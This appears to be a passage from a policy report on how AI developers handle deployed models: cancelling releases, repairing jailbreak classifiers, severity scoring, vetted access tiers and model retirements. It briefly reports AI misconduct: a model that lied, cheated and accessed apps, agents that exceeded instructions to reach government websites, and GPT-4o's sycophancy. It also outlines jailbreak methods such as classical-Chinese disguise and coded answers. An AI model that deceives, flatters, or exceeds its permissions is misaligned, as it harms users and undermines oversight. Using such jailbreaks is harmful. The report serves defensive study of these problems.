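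News reports differed on whether OpenAI had postponed or cancelled the release. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay, while CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model. OpenAI told the Journal that it would focus on making later models safer. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

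No customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, so no service stopped and nobody needed a fallback. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). They waited seven weeks for an improvement instead of losing a tool they relied on. OpenAI gave up any revenue from the launch during that time and risked falling behind competitors.

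Because holding back a model before release costs less than suspending it afterwards, the developer also needs less evidence to justify it. If holding back the model in the worked example cost $0.2 million a day, doing so would be better than an unrestricted release at any daily chance of harm above 1 in 50,000. Suspending the same model after release required a chance above 1 in 3,333, which is 15 times higher. OpenAI could act on poor test results without showing that the model had harmed anyone.

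Cancelling a release works only if testers find the problem before it, and it doesn't protect anyone from the developer's own use of the model, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. In the week before the cancellation, OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

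## Repairing safeguards on a model in service

A developer that learns of a jailbreak in a released model can often leave the model running and repair the safeguard that failed. The developer usually repairs a classifier, because replacing that small system doesn't require changing the large model.

### How a developer closes a hole

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates the classifier it sells to businesses. Staff first reproduce a jailbreak to confirm that it gets harmful requests past the classifier. They then write a description of the technique and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.

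A classifier trained on 30 prompts might learn their wording and miss a paraphrase, so the next step is to generate variants. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) had a language model summarise the strategy behind one jailbreak and then imitate it for other harmful requests. Sangfor's system extracts rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to requests that staff have already labelled. One attack disguised requests by translating them into classical Chinese. Sangfor rewrote harmless requests in the same way, so that the classifier would not treat classical Chinese itself as a sign of danger. Each round produces about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless.

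The developer then retrains the classifier on these examples or lowers the score at which the classifier blocks a request. Lowering the score needs no training and can serve as a stopgap, but it affects every user. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that teaching an existing classifier about a new threat can weaken its detection of old ones, while retraining it in full takes substantial resources. Sangfor retrains from the base model each time, using everything it has kept from earlier rounds. This is practical because its classifier has only 1.7 billion weights.

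Before releasing a repaired classifier, staff test whether it misses attacks, wrongly blocks requests or performs worse on older threats. Sangfor uses the F1 score, which falls when the classifier makes either of the first two errors. The new version must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If two attempts at repair fail, people take over.

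A developer can also run the new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, to see how many requests it would refuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an Anthropic system this way for a month in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which is longer than an urgent repair can wait.

Staff have to keep monitoring a model after deployment because attackers change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of data and found that the detector got worse over the following nine months. Sangfor's system looks for live conversations that differ in meaning from anything in the training data. When it finds a cluster of at least 30, staff decide whether the cluster is a new kind of harm or just a new topic.

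### Alternatives to a new classifier

Retraining the model changes the weights themselves, so it also protects customers of a cloud provider that doesn't run the developer's classifiers. However, it costs more and can alter behaviour unrelated to the jailbreak. Some researchers try to remove the dangerous knowledge altogether, which they call unlearning. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) cautions that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore what a model has unlearned, and that a model may work out the missing facts from related ones it still has.

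Changing the model's instructions is quicker. The developer adds text to every request that tells the model how to handle a particular jailbreak. Peng and colleagues tested a version in which a language model wrote the text, which was then appended to users' prompts. This worked better than retraining the classifier when the defences had only the original jailbreaks to work from. Extra variants of those jailbreaks improved it little, and with them the retrained classifier did better.

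The developer can also send risky requests to a weaker model. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, initially Claude Opus 4.8. A user whose harmless request is blocked by mistake then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer. Rerouting protects against misuse only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability or has adequate safeguards of its own.

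Anthropic initially hid the safeguard for one category of requests, those about developing frontier language models. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted its documentation as saying that Fable 5 would become less effective at these requests without telling the user. A day later, Willison noted that Anthropic had apologised after protests and said it would make the safeguard visible. A visible safeguard helps attackers learn which requests trigger it. But users who don't know about a safeguard can't report when it is triggered by mistake, and they may rely on a deliberately weakened answer.

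### The safety margin around Fable 5

A classifier that blocks only clearly harmful requests will miss harmful ones that look innocent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block any request that does not look very clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these probably harmless blocked requests the safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

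The margin also protects against some jailbreaks. In what Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak, the user gets past the classifier but reaches only the margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June 2026.

These categories were tested when Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one instance the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic considered this minor. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

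That judgement is reasonable about the danger but less convincing about whether the classifiers should have blocked the demonstration. In July Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should stop. It put finding flaws that other tools can already find in a low-risk category, where it expects to allow many requests, and developing exploits in a high-risk category that it intends to block. The demonstration therefore seems to have included something Anthropic meant to block, even if the result was unremarkable.

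After a government order led Anthropic to suspend the model, the company trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it gives little indication of how the classifier would handle a different one. The new classifier blocks more attempts at that technique, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how many more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both the old and new ones were extraordinarily strong. Its assessment therefore doesn't show how much the repair added.

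Anthropic later loosened a different safeguard. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate permitted from restricted content. They consulted experts, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked it.

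Users can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic gave a figure for false alarms, but says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful requests.

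### Why rare attacks make false alarms expensive

Nearly all requests are harmless, so even a small error rate on them produces many wrongful blocks. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 99 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, or about 50,000 a day. Making the classifier strict enough to catch the last harmful request would double the wrongful blocks to about 100,000 a day.

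| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks per harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99 | About 50,000 | About 505 |
| Stricter | 100 | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |

Even at the normal setting, only about one in 500 blocked requests is harmful. The stricter setting stops one more attack a day but blocks another 50,000 harmless requests. If each wrongful block caused a user 10 cents' worth of trouble, stopping that attack would cost $5,000. That is worth paying to prevent a request that could lead to a pandemic, but not one that would produce an offensive poem. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model improves the tradeoff because each mistake causes the user less trouble.

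A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested would have refused 0.05% of live traffic, or 5,000 requests a day in the example. An earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38%, equivalent to 38,000. In the newer system, a detector that uses very little compute checks the model's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier. Because the detector refuses nothing by itself, its threshold for flagging an exchange can be low.

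The 99% in the example is also a rate per request, and attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can close an account after repeated blocks. Developers still need to measure how long a determined person takes to break in, as well as how many prompts the classifier stops.

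### Experiments on repair and robustness

Some recent systems are designed to gather information about attacks before anyone uses them against the product. *GuardrailAgent* (November 2026) periodically searches for new jailbreak research and summarises each method in a library that its detector uses. This could shorten the delay between an attack's publication and a defence against it, but it helps less against attacks that remain secret.

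In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of repair in October, activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs without altering its weights. They collected 400 cases in which open models had given usable harmful answers, then applied four steering methods to four small models. For each case they wrote 19 variants of the harmful request and 10 harmless requests that shared its structure or vocabulary.

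The results show that a repair can work against an attack and still make the model refuse harmless requests. On one of Google's Gemma models, the least selective method raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 18% to 87%, but cut the share of similar harmless requests answered from 99% to 28%. The best result came from a more selective method on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which refused about 93% of harmful requests and still answered 94% of harmless ones. A general knowledge test can miss this damage. On a Llama model, one method lowered the score on such a test by only 0.07 percentage points, while the share of similar harmless requests answered fell by 26 points. Classifiers may behave differently, but the experiment gives developers good reason to test a repair on harmless requests that closely resemble the attack.

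In August Ming and colleagues reported that Sangfor's system, in live use between April and June 2026, handled 15 new threats and closed 14. A typical round took about 16 hours, or 24 with an extra stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The one failure was an attack in a language with little available text. The models that write the training examples were weak in such languages, so the examples were poor.

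Among the six threats the study examined closely, the classifier initially caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling. It caught 97% of role-play attacks, but only because it was suspicious of role-play in general, and it wrongly blocked 67% of the harmless examples. After repair, it caught 99% of the gambling requests and 98% of the role-play attacks, and wrongly blocked less than 2% of harmless examples for each threat. Scores on six general safety tests barely changed or rose slightly. The company was testing its own product. The error rates also come from test sets built around each threat, so they can't be applied to ordinary traffic. The updated classifier also did well on three published attacks it had not been trained on, which is better evidence that it had learned more than the original prompts.

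*DARWIN* (July 2026) continuously trains a classifier against an automated attacker that generates new jailbreaks. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, more than any system it was compared with. At that rate, it would still miss 5 of the 100 daily attacks in the earlier example.

In January, in the largest test with human attackers, Cunningham and colleagues asked people to find a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

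| Classifier system | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One check that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with the cheap internal detector | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers attacked the final system for about 1,700 hours, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in sufficient detail. However, one discovery is a small number for comparing the systems. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have expected about 3.7 discoveries in 198,000 attempts, and they would have made one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the questions changed between rounds. The reduction in computation is much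 more certain than the gain in robustness.

In the original rapid-repair experiment, from November 2024, Peng and colleagues gave each defence one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies, plus 1,000 generated variants per strategy. Retraining a classifier on this material cut the attacks' success rate more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of altered versions of the same strategies, such as one that used Morse code instead of a simpler cipher, more than 15-fold. The average success rate across the original and altered attacks was 12% without the generated variants and about 1.3% with them. The target models are now old, and the attackers in the experiment did not study the repaired defence and adapt to it, as real attackers would.

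### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

A developer that receives many reports has to decide which weaknesses to fix first. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's July draft scores cybersecurity jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts |
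| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | Anyone can find it online |

The sum of the scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Staff may raise the final level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix, or if it combines dangerously with another open flaw. This discretion matters because adding up scores can understate the severity of a jailbreak that is hard to find and use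 but gives experts a great deal of help.

Capability gain depends on which other tools exist. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would also score close to zero, because other models could reproduce all of it. A developer that chooses the comparison models for its own score has an interest in the result, which is a reason to let outsiders check it.

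Anthropic called the scale an early draft and does not appear to have published a later version, so it is still a proposal rather than an industry standard. The scale covers only cybersecurity. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also said it was forming a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

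Those channels are still narrow. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 as unusually open because researchers can submit findings without a confidentiality agreement and publish them after agreeing on the timing. The programme doesn't pay researchers and accepts only cybersecurity jailbreaks. Most other laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

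### When repair is enough

Repair works best when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do harm, because the developer then has time to notice the weakness and fix it. Peng and colleagues caution against relying on rapid repair alone where one harmful answer could cause substantial damage.

Faster repair also does little to reduce exposure when an attack goes unnoticed for a long time. If a jailbreak circulates for eight weeks before anyone reports it, cutting the repair time from 65 hours to 20 would shorten the total exposure time by only about 3%. A developer in that position would gain more from better monitoring.

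Some repairs block only the known attack. Peng and colleagues found that filters that matched patterns of text did very well against the original jailbreaks but lost much more of their effect than the retrained classifier when the attacks changed. Other weaknesses come from the safeguard's design. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could scatter a harmful question through innocent text, or have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless by itself. Training on more examples might have stopped particular codes, but a classifier that read only the answer would still have lacked the context to understand it. Anthropic therefore checked the request and answer together. If a jailbreak reveals an ability that testers had missed, even a sound repair doesn't restore the original case for release.

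The most direct way to test whether a repair will last is to let skilled attackers invent new methods against the repaired system. The result still depends on who the attackers are. Participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that got Anthropic's earlier two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. If new testers bypass the repaired safeguard within hours, the developer should restrict the model while redesigning it.

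## Narrowing who may use a model and for what

A developer that doesn't yet trust its safeguards can keep a model running for fewer people or fewer purposes. Most such limits depend on telling users apart. The developer may know little more about a user than an email address, a payment method and an IP address, and people who want to get round a limit will try to pose as permitted users.

| Limit | What the developer must know | Common ways round it |
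|---|---|---|
| Ban an account | Which other accounts the same person controls | Opening or buying another account |
| Verify identity | Who is behind the account | False or borrowed identities; a verified person acting for someone else |
| Cap volume | How much one person uses across all accounts | Spreading requests over many accounts |
| Block a region | Where the user is, and who owns the company | Proxies, foreign subsidiaries, resellers |
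| Remove a feature | Nothing about the user | Rebuilding the feature with other software |
| Reserve a capability for vetted users | Who the users are, what work they do and how they protect their accounts | Stolen logins; approved customers who share or resell access |

### Bans, quotas and resellers

Bans do little against a well-funded opponent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and went through commercial resellers, who replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the data-collection requests with those of unrelated customers.

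A cap on each account would not have stopped the campaigns. They averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so even under a lifetime limit of 1,000, the labs could have completed all 16 million by spreading them evenly across their accounts. A quota restrains a determined user only when new accounts are hard to get.

Anthropic identified the campaigns by linking accounts through evidence such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It then tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most.

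Some limits apply to everyone, so the developer doesn't need to identify individual users. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to paying ChatGPT users in February 2026, it held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model on a large scale (Fortune, 2026). Removing web browsing or fine-tuning also limits everyone. Customers with API access can often replace browsing by connecting their own search tool. Fine-tuning is harder to replace, because customers without the weights can train the model only through the developer's service.

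### Regional blocks

OpenAI does not offer its API directly in China, Russia or Iran, but unofficial resellers serve people there. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such resellers in the code published with research papers. Of 92 projects that called language models through an API, all from two 2024 conferences, 21 used at least one reseller. A wider search for the same resellers' addresses found 17 services in 187 papers, mostly by authors at institutions in regions such as China. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

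Buyers do not always get the model they pay for. The researchers tested 24 model connections sold by three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Some people who evade a regional block may therefore be using a weaker model than they think, which reduces the danger somewhat, but a reseller that supplies the real model still lets them bypass the block completely.

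### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved users. Outside those fields, the two should perform almost identically. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's document *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

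The case for selling a less protected version is that other controls can replace the safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed this for trusted users if the company could show that the other controls gave equivalent assurance. It suggested combining vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and incident response plans.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited an early version of Mythos to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, as described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). It added 150 more organisations in June, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access, set out in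 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. All three include Mythos, along with Opus and Sonnet models whose cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic loosens to match the tier.

| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
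| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the work they want to do. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can offer an accreditation or recent credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

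Several rules target shared accounts and resale. Defense Access customers must replace their API keys, the codes that identify their software to Anthropic, at least every seven days, so a leaked key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, long-lived keys won't work. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. A security firm can get separate approval to use Claude on behalf of clients, but the clients may see only finished work and can't prompt the model themselves.

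Approval for cybersecurity work leaves the biology safeguards in place. Life scientists apply through a separate programme.

Anthropic stores Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Some customers have an agreement that Anthropic will store nothing, and eligible ones can keep that agreement for internal work. Anthropic is also building a system that will run the same automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until the system is ready, most Amazon Bedrock customers can't join the programme, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated alerts.

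### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 because the wording of a request often does not reveal its purpose. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing software or from somebody planning to attack it. OpenAI therefore looks for evidence about the user.

In April, while about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its access scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that access should depend on objective criteria which software can increasingly check. The most trusted users got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work. Fable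 and Mythos, by contrast, are the same model with different safeguards.

The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol for defensive work. Red extends this to stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and gives access to specialised cybersecurity models. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Paying more doesn't guarantee approval, and customers may not resell access or build it into products for others.

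Individuals who want Blue must also own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. The passkey on it can't be copied, which makes an approved account harder to steal or share. But the owner can still log in and run requests for somebody else.

Daybreak approval does not exempt customers from data storage. OpenAI arranges that exemption separately, and warned in April that customers who have it might face limits on its more permissive models. To use GPT-6 Cyber, these customers must first set up an additional process for safety checks.

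### Access taken away after release

These tiers determine who gets a capability initially. A developer that narrows access later must work out which existing users should lose the capability.

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places where it does not sell Claude, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had been getting around its regional block through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. To enforce the new rule, Anthropic must know who owns a customer, which it can't tell from an internet address. The change could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

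OpenAI withdrew Daybreak Blue from some approved individuals in August 2026 after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported losing access after more than a month and then failing the new check. OpenAI has not said how many people it removed. Individuals who already had access also needed a security key to keep it, and OpenAI moved the deadline for obtaining one from 1 September to 1 October.

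In January 2026, xAI restricted image generation by its chatbot Grok because people had been using it to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. xAI first limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers, who could still make the same pictures. Days later it announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Paying for the tool did not make users less likely to misuse it, so the second measure, which restricted what the tool would do, was better aimed.

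Concerns about ownership, a faulty check and visible misuse prompted these changes. None involved a developer discovering that a released model was more capable than it had believed and then reserving the dangerous ability for vetted users. That response is therefore largely untested, but existing access tiers should make it faster. A developer that has already verified its security customers can tighten safeguards for everyone else without cutting those customers off. It must, however, have verified the characteristic the restriction depends on. In June 2026 Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so an order to exclude foreigners led it to suspend two models for everyone.

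### Who bears the cost

Vetting turns away some legitimate researchers, and they may never learn why. One user completed OpenAI's identity check but was still refused. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, support staff replied that they couldn't explain or change the result, and that the scheme allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI now lets some people try again, though support staff still can't override a decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Approved users also run into blocks, because both companies keep some safeguards on in every tier.

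Large organisations can qualify more easily. An in-house team applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access can point to the cybersecurity section of its company's annual report or to a security certificate, and it must already have background checks and company-controlled devices. Independent researchers can't apply for that tier. This disadvantages those who write exploits to show that a flaw is serious, although the lower tier covers open-source maintainers and independent bug hunters.

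The privacy risk is greater for security work than for most other uses. A tester's prompts may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet, so a month of stored prompts would be valuable to a thief. Collecting identity documents creates another store of sensitive data. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* states that an outside company, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, but does not use them to train models.

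Users abroad face more obstacles. Daybreak isn't available in every region. When Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5 in June, US organisations got it back first, while foreign partners waited for further talks with the US government. Researchers who turn to resellers risk publishing results about the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues want authors to disclose where their results came from, but they don't treat using a reseller as misconduct in itself, because official access can be expensive or unavailable.

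### Keeping a model available to defenders

The main argument for restricting a model despite these drawbacks is that defenders can keep using it, which they couldn't do after a shutdown. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the flaw.

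A small group of approved users can protect many people when its members maintain widely shared software. A repair to the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, reaches organisations that could never have qualified for Mythos. Narrow access does much less for a hospital whose weaknesses lie in its own custom software or network setup, because nobody outside will look for them. To address this, Anthropic started in August to build Mythos 5 into security tools that defenders already use, as *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains. A hospital could benefit without passing the checks for direct access, provided it can afford the tools and has staff to make the repairs.

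## Switching off a hosted model that customers depend on

When neither repairs nor access limits are enough, the developer of a hosted model can stop serving it entirely. This takes little technical effort, and most of the difficulty falls on customers who have built software around that model.

### What happens to a customer's software

A program that uses a hosted model names the model in every request, often specifying a dated version such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". Once the developer retires that version, the request usually fails. Under Anthropic's retirement policy, *Model deprecations*, the program receives error 404 ("not found"). Microsoft's Foundry, a cloud service for running AI models from several developers, returns error 410 ("gone"). A program that runs rarely may not fail until long after the switch-off. The automation company Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model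 deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows built on two retiring Claude models would fail when they next ran.

The supplier can instead redirect requests to another model. Google announced on 8 October 2026 that it was sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Existing programs may keep working, but the new model can differ in price and in the requests it accepts. On 1 December Google began redirecting Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to 3.8 Flash at the newer model's rates. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists several changes accompanying this move that could break existing programs. For example, Google had removed some settings that control the randomness of answers, and programmers could no longer write the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

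The new model may accept a request but return an answer that does not suit the program receiving it. A replacement may write longer summaries, leave out fields from structured data or use tools in a different order, according to a summary of Microsoft's advice on changing models by the technology blog news.baeke.info (2026). These changes need not cause an error, so users may notice the problem before the operator's monitoring detects it.

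Agents are especially sensitive to such changes because one task can involve many steps. Suppose the old model handles each step correctly 99.9% of the time and its replacement does so 99% of the time. Over 50 independent steps, the share of tasks completed without a mistake would fall from about 95% to about 61%. Customers can often recover some of the loss by rewriting their prompts, which they had adjusted by trial and error to suit the old model.

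Fine-tuned versions are harder to replace because a customer can't transfer its fine-tuning to a different base model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base models. Customers would normally train a new version on a newer base model, but OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. On 6 January 2027, the last eligible customers will lose the ability to start training jobs, eight days before fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o stop working on OpenAI's API.

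If a supplier withdraws a model because it is dangerous, returning an error lets customers know they have lost the model. Redirecting their requests to another model keeps their services running but could preserve the danger. Databricks, a data company that resells access to models, temporarily redirects requests when a developer gives too little notice of a retirement. It does so only if the replacement costs the same and works with existing programs, so it usually chooses the next minor version. That version is the least disruptive substitute, but it is also the most likely to share a dangerous capability with the original.

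### OpenAI's withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024 and has since withdrawn versions of it three times. These withdrawals show how quickly a developer can act and how users respond, although none followed a model crossing a danger threshold.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily (sycophancy). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the update had done well in tests, although some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could move this fast because it still had a working earlier version and users didn't have to change anything to receive it.

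OpenAI next removed the whole model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman assured users they would get ample notice of any future retirement.

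On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Many users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

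Some GPT-4o users objected to safeguards in its replacement, GPT-5.2. Fortune reported that OpenAI had added these partly to discourage the kind of social relationships that people had formed with GPT-4o, so these users wanted to keep a trait that OpenAI was trying to reduce. A developer that withdraws a model over a similar trait should expect the strongest protests from the people most exposed to that trait, which makes their loyalty weak evidence that the model is harmless.

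Leaving ChatGPT did not end GPT-4o's service elsewhere. The dates below come from OpenAI and Microsoft.

| Where people used GPT-4o | Date access ended or will end | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary conversations | 13 February 2026 | Automatic move to a newer model |
| Microsoft's standard service, two versions from 2024 | 31 March 2026 | Automatic move to GPT-5.1 |
| Custom chatbots in business and education accounts | 3 April 2026 | Automatic move to a newer model |
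| OpenAI's API, remaining dated text versions | 14 January 2027 | Customer must change the model name |
| Fine-tuned versions on Microsoft's service | 1 October 2027 | Customer must find a replacement |

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains the automatic moves in ChatGPT. Developers also lost access to a separate API version of GPT-4o tuned for chat in February 2026. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that they had about three months to switch.

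By these dates, fine-tuned copies on Microsoft's service will outlast the model in ChatGPT by more than 19 months. That is convenient in a commercial retirement, but after a safety withdrawal it would let businesses build products on a model that consumers had lost. OpenAI also had little reason to hurry in 2026, whereas evidence of serious danger would have given it a stronger answer to protesters. So although the reversal in August 2025 shows that a developer can undo a commercial decision within days when paying customers are affected, it doesn't show that a developer would back down over withdrawing a dangerous model.

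### How much notice suppliers promise

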